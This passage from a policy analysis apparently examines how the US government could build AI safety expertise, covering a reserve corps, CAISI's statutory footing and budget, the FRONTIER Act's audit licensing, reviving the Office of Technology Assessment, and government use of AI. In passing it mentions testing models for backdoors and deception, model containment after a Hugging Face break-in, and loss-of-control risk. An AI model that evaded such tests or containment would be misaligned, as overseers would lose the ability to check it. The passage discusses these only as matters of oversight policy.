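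The plan's most ambitious proposal is a national AI reserve corps. Its members would get security clearances in advance, train together and keep their ordinary jobs until the government called them up. Congress would have to pass a law to give them pay and job protection similar to those of military reservists. It passed similar job protection for the Federal Emergency Management Agency's reservists in 2022.

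The corps need not be expensive. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, estimates that a federal AI expert costs about $350,000 a year in full. At that rate, 200 reservists training for ten working days a year would cost around $3 million annually, plus the cost of clearances, exercises and a small permanent staff.

The plan acknowledges that AI companies would want the same people during the same crisis. In the grid case, the people who know the model best would work for the company that built it, which would need them to find out what had gone wrong. Reservists from other companies would be free to help but would see a competitor's secrets. IFP also describes building tests for backdoors as an open research problem, so even a fully cleared team that arrived in March might find nothing by April.

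Some of the delay can be avoided without a corps. The grid operators are not federal agencies, and they could pay uncleared specialists to examine the model on their own premises. Only people who had to read intelligence about the adversary would need clearances. The plan also proposes "zero-hour" contracts, which keep outside experts on retainer, and an inventory of the AI security experts each agency already has. The inventory should come first because it is cheap, needs no new law and would show officials whom to call.

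### Putting CAISI into law

No statute establishes CAISI, so a commerce secretary can rename it, move it or give it new priorities. Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act would establish it in statute. The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June, as reported in Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

| Proposal | Money for CAISI | Period | Position in early December 2026 |
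|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | $20 million a year | 2027–2032 | Approved in committee, apparently no floor vote |
| Great American AI Act | $100 million a year, plus fees | 2027–2029 | Apparently still a discussion draft |
| IFP's "limited" plan | $26 million a year | Not fixed | Proposal |
| IFP's "equipped" plan | $84 million a year | Not fixed | Proposal |

The two bills authorise spending but do not provide the money. The appropriations committees decide each year how much an agency gets. The $20 million in the AI Security and Innovation Act is twice what the committees gave CAISI for 2026, but less than the administration requested for 2027.

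Obernolte himself called the $20 million insufficient. He offered amendments to raise it to $100 million and to lift the bill's cap on technical experts, but withdrew both, admitting that nobody yet knew the right numbers. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also favoured more money but did not want to endanger the bill. The committee agreed unanimously that CAISI should exist but put off deciding its size.

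The Great American AI Act would give CAISI more money but also many more duties. It lists 27, including detecting AI-generated content, helping agencies fight fraud and listing occupations that need more training. Much of the $100 million would therefore go to work other than catastrophic risk. CAISI could also charge large developers and auditors fees and spend the money without waiting for Congress. The Food and Drug Administration has charged drug companies for reviews since 1992. Critics of that system worry that an agency grows too attentive to the companies that fund it, and CAISI would have far fewer companies to charge.

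One of the draft's most useful provisions would require the White House to include CAISI's director in any process it convened among agencies on AI policy, and would let the director send assessments straight to the National Security Council. It would cost almost nothing. The provision would have made CAISI's testers harder to overlook before officials restricted Anthropic's models in June, though it would not have forced officials to listen to them.

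Two other provisions could weaken the office. If a company gave CAISI information about one of its activities under the section on CAISI's duties, the draft would forbid governments to use that information to regulate the activity. This would encourage companies to be frank. But the same section has CAISI review audit results, so a developer's lawyers might argue that the ban covers those results too.

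The section would also expire three years after becoming law. Outside audits would be due after one year and every six months after that, which leaves time for four or five rounds. Few senior researchers would leave a secure job for such a short-lived office. The draft would displace many state laws for the same three years, and a safety group objected that it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

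#### After the elections

The FRONTIER Act came out of the same draft. Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party. Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reported that one of them, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee vote in September and, after the Hugging Face break-in, new language on containing models. On 9 September the bill was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

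A week later, Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the chance of action before the midterms was essentially gone. The next day, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven AI bills that left committee over the summer had reached the House floor.

The elections of 3 November do not seem to have advanced any of these measures. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors have since revised their text, but there is no sign of a floor vote on it or on the AI Security and Innovation Act. Any bill that has not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

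Parts of the bills could still pass as part of the annual defence bill, one of the few that Congress treats as compulsory. The previous one contained nearly two dozen AI provisions (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). Hiring powers or a legal basis for CAISI might fit there more easily than a licensing system. But legislators have little time to examine late additions to a huge bill and could overlook the cost of carrying them out, as California's legislators did with SB 53.

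### What $84 million would buy

IFP calculated its budgets by listing the tasks that the AI Action Plan and Secretary Lutnick had given CAISI and estimating the staff each would need. It consulted people at testing organisations and compared its figures with staffing at bodies such as UK AISI.

With $26 million, the limited version of CAISI could run basic tests on new American and foreign models and set some early standards. With $84 million, the equipped version could test more models more often, work closely with the intelligence agencies and help run a centre where banks and utilities report AI-enabled attacks. Of the $84 million, IFP proposes spending $24.6 million on developing tests and standards, $13.7 million on running tests and following the field, $10.2 million on sharing results and working with industry, and $3.5 million on bringing in leading researchers. This $52 million would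 pay for about 150 people at $350,000 each. The remaining $32 million would cover support staff, overheads, contracts and computing.

The total is credible, since Britain spends about as much on UK AISI. IFP's comparison by share of government spending, which would require $850 million from America, is less persuasive because testing a model for biological risks costs about the same in a large country as in a small one.

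The estimate for computing looks low. IFP sets it at 8% of spending on staff and overheads, or less than $6 million. Agents that work for hours or days are expensive to test, and if CAISI ran short of computing, it would have to accept free computing from the companies. IFP also assumes the same salary for everyone, which it acknowledges is too low for senior technical staff.

Congress could provide the money most simply through an ordinary appropriation. If it refused, the administration could move some from elsewhere in NIST. NIST's main research account is about $1.1 billion, and roughly 70% of that is flexible. Raising CAISI's budget from the requested $27 million to $84 million would take about 7% of the flexible part, and other NIST laboratories would lose the work that money funds. The Commerce Department also has a fund, but it is for one-off expenses and so cannot pay permanent staff.

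IFP also supports the EPIC Act, which would create a foundation through which companies and philanthropies could support NIST's work. The National Institutes of Health has had a similar foundation since the 1990s. A foundation could create a conflict of interest for CAISI, because the most likely corporate donors include companies whose models CAISI tests.

IFP's main evidence that the government was unprepared is the confusion after Anthropic released Mythos to selected organisations in spring 2026. Weeks later, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend the country's critical infrastructure, still had no access to the model. A larger CAISI might have warned other agencies earlier, but it could not have given the cybersecurity agency access. More money would also not ensure that anyone listened to CAISI's testers.

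### Should CAISI leave NIST?

The sponsors of the Great American AI Act seem to have changed their minds about who should license auditors. Their June draft gave the job to CAISI, inside NIST. Seven weeks later, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gave it to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

The case for keeping the testers at NIST is that companies show it unreleased models partly because it cannot punish them. If the same people could fine a developer, the developer's lawyers would want to approve every conversation. NIST also has long experience with measurement, and the testers' small office might lose some of its best people if it moved.

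Supporters of moving CAISI's testers out of NIST argue that a regulator without its own testers has to trust another organization's, and that NIST's position in government has given CAISI little influence. Josh Hawley's bill would put mandatory testing in the Energy Department, whose laboratories already employ nuclear weapons experts and people with security clearances. Others want the White House to manage CAISI's staff directly.

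The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974, after complaints that it put promotion first. CAISI risks a similar conflict because it is now the AI industry's main contact in government and also tests its models. Giving enforcement to the Under Secretary while leaving the testers at NIST would avoid some of that conflict, provided that the Under Secretary could order tests and had to respond to the results in writing.

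The commerce secretary can probably move CAISI now without new legislation, because no statute requires it to be part of NIST. If Congress first put it in NIST by law, moving it would take another act.

### Buying expertise from auditors

The government could license private auditors instead of hiring enough experts to examine every developer itself. Under the July FRONTIER Act, a developer would have to retain and pay an independent verification organisation if, over the previous three years, it had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for this model, argues that competing auditors would improve their methods faster than a statute could, and that the government could revoke a licence when an auditor's work failed in practice. Americans for Responsible Innovation is more guarded, welcoming the bill as better than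 the June draft but calling for critical changes (*FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, 2026).

The government could manage with fewer experts under this system, but these experts would still have to make difficult technical judgements. The table lists the main judgements under the two texts.

| Decision | What officials must be able to judge |
|---|---|
| Grant a licence | Whether the auditor's proposed tests would catch each kind of catastrophic risk, and whether its funding leaves it independent |
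| Accept a report | Whether the results support the conclusion, and how much the developer kept from the auditor |
| Order another audit | Which findings are doubtful enough to repeat |
| Revoke a licence | Whether new technology has made the auditor's methods obsolete, and whether the auditor or the developer caused a failure |

The Under Secretary would have to find that "every element" of the auditor's plan is adequate before granting a licence. Someone who has never designed a test for deception in a model could not honestly make that finding. The bill's panels of outside experts would help, but many of the experts would have worked for the developers or the auditors. An official would also still have to decide which experts to believe when they disagreed.

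This work might take roughly three full-time staff. Suppose six developers each have two audits a year, as in the June draft. Reading and questioning each report takes 150 hours, and the office repeats the main tests in three of the twelve audits, at 600 hours each. It also considers four licence applications at 450 hours each. The total is 5,400 hours a year, and a full-time post provides 1,800.

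However, three people could not cover biology, cyberattacks, loss of control and the auditors' finances. The minimum would depend on the range of subjects, and eight or ten specialists seems more realistic. They would have to be very good, because they would be checking the work of experts who earned more and had seen the developer's systems from the inside.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when a regulator delegates technical work without maintaining its own expertise. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the plane. The agency's engineers did not fully understand the flight-control software that contributed to two crashes, which killed 346 people. Independent AI auditors should be less biased than a manufacturer's employees, but the officials overseeing them could be just as poorly informed.

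Financial auditing offers a better model. After the Enron scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002, and its inspectors re-examine some of each large accounting firm's audits every year. The June draft would allow something similar by letting CAISI order extra audits to reproduce earlier findings. But if the developer also chose who repeated the work, the check would be weaker than one by the government's own staff.

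Bankruptcies also test financial auditors' work every year. Catastrophic AI failures would be rare, so a careless AI auditor could look competent for a decade. Fathom's plan to revoke licences after failures in practice would therefore have to rely on near misses, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. Officials would need to see those incidents directly and understand them well enough to ask why the auditor had missed the warning signs.

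### Bringing back the Office of Technology Assessment

Congress once employed its own technology experts at the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which it created in 1972. OTA produced about 750 reports on subjects from nuclear war to genetic engineering. A board with equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats from both chambers oversaw the office. OTA's analysts set out policy options without recommending one, so members of either party could use the same report.

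Republicans won control of Congress in 1994 promising to shrink government, and the next year they abolished OTA, partly to show they would cut Congress too. OTA was then spending $22 million a year, perhaps $45–50 million in today's money. Critics complained that its reports arrived too late to affect votes and repeated work others could do. Some conservatives also thought it leaned left, and remembered its sceptical studies of President Reagan's missile defence programme.

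Congress stopped funding OTA but never repealed the law that created it, so Congress could revive OTA with an appropriation and a new board. In 2019 the House Appropriations Committee approved $6 million to restart it, but the final budget did not include the money. At IFP's cost per expert, $6 million would pay for about 17 people.

Opponents of reviving OTA point out that GAO now does much of this work. In 2019 GAO set up a Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team, which publishes long studies and two-page explainers on new technologies and answers questions from congressional offices. A study for Congress by the National Academy of Public Administration that year favoured strengthening GAO and the Congressional Research Service over recreating OTA.

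GAO's team is a better substitute for OTA's reports than for OTA's relationship with legislators. OTA's board gave a dozen members of Congress a personal stake in its work, and its analysts spent months with the committees that had requested each study. GAO mainly audits federal programmes, so its staff are good at finding out whether an agency followed instructions. GAO is less suited to advising a committee on whether to prefer licences or audits, particularly if it will later have to audit the result.

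OTA's major studies often took about two years, which would be too slow for AI. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors, for example, changed how it treats state laws within five months. A revived office, or a larger GAO team, would need a few specialists who could answer a committee's question in a day or two, and would reserve long studies for subjects that change less, such as how to license auditors.

Without such an office, House members have formed a new AI safety caucus, which, Smalley reports, plans to have AI developers, independent experts and government officials brief lawmakers. This is a sensible start, but House caucuses have no budgets of their own, so the caucus will depend on members' busy aides and on experts who volunteer their time, many of whom will work for AI companies. A permanent staff could check the experts' claims and would still be there after the caucus's founders had left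 Congress.

### Letting AI do some of the work

*The AI Adoption Gap*, a paper from the research group Forethought, suggests that government stretch its scarce expertise by using AI. If companies use AI to work much faster and the government does not, officials will fall further behind the people they are supposed to oversee. The paper argues for steady adoption now, partly because an agency that waits until a crisis will adopt AI hastily and badly. Adoption mostly requires better purchasing and security approvals rather than new laws, and the software costs little compared with staff.

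A small office could gain a lot from AI tools. On the earlier assumptions, California's two report readers would have time to investigate 13 simple incidents a year if 12 developers sent risk summaries. If AI tools halved the time they spent on the summaries, they could investigate 25. The office would still need skilled staff to recognise a bad summary when the tools missed the problem.

The most serious objection is that a government that depends on AI will be less willing to regulate it. If an agency's daily work runs on one company's model, ordering the company to switch the model off would immediately disrupt that work, and the company would know this when negotiating with the agency. Officials who find AI useful every day may also come to think it is safe, although a model's skill at summarising documents is little evidence of whether it could help someone make a weapon.

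There is little evidence either way. Republican officials use AI more than Democratic ones and are often warier of regulation, but that wariness could come from their views on the role of government rather than from using AI. The June order against Anthropic shows that the administration could act against a leading AI company. But the administration was already hostile to Anthropic, and the order might have been harder to sign if federal agencies had relied on the company's models for essential work.

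Dependence on a single supplier is easier to prevent than to undo. An agency can buy from several companies, run some downloadable models on its own machines and practise working without its main supplier for a week. An office that reads incident reports should never let a developer's model assess that developer's own report. Forethought itself warns that hasty adoption could let others exploit government systems. Its case for adopting AI is strongest for offices that already have people who can check the output, and weakest for those that hope to use AI because they lack such people.
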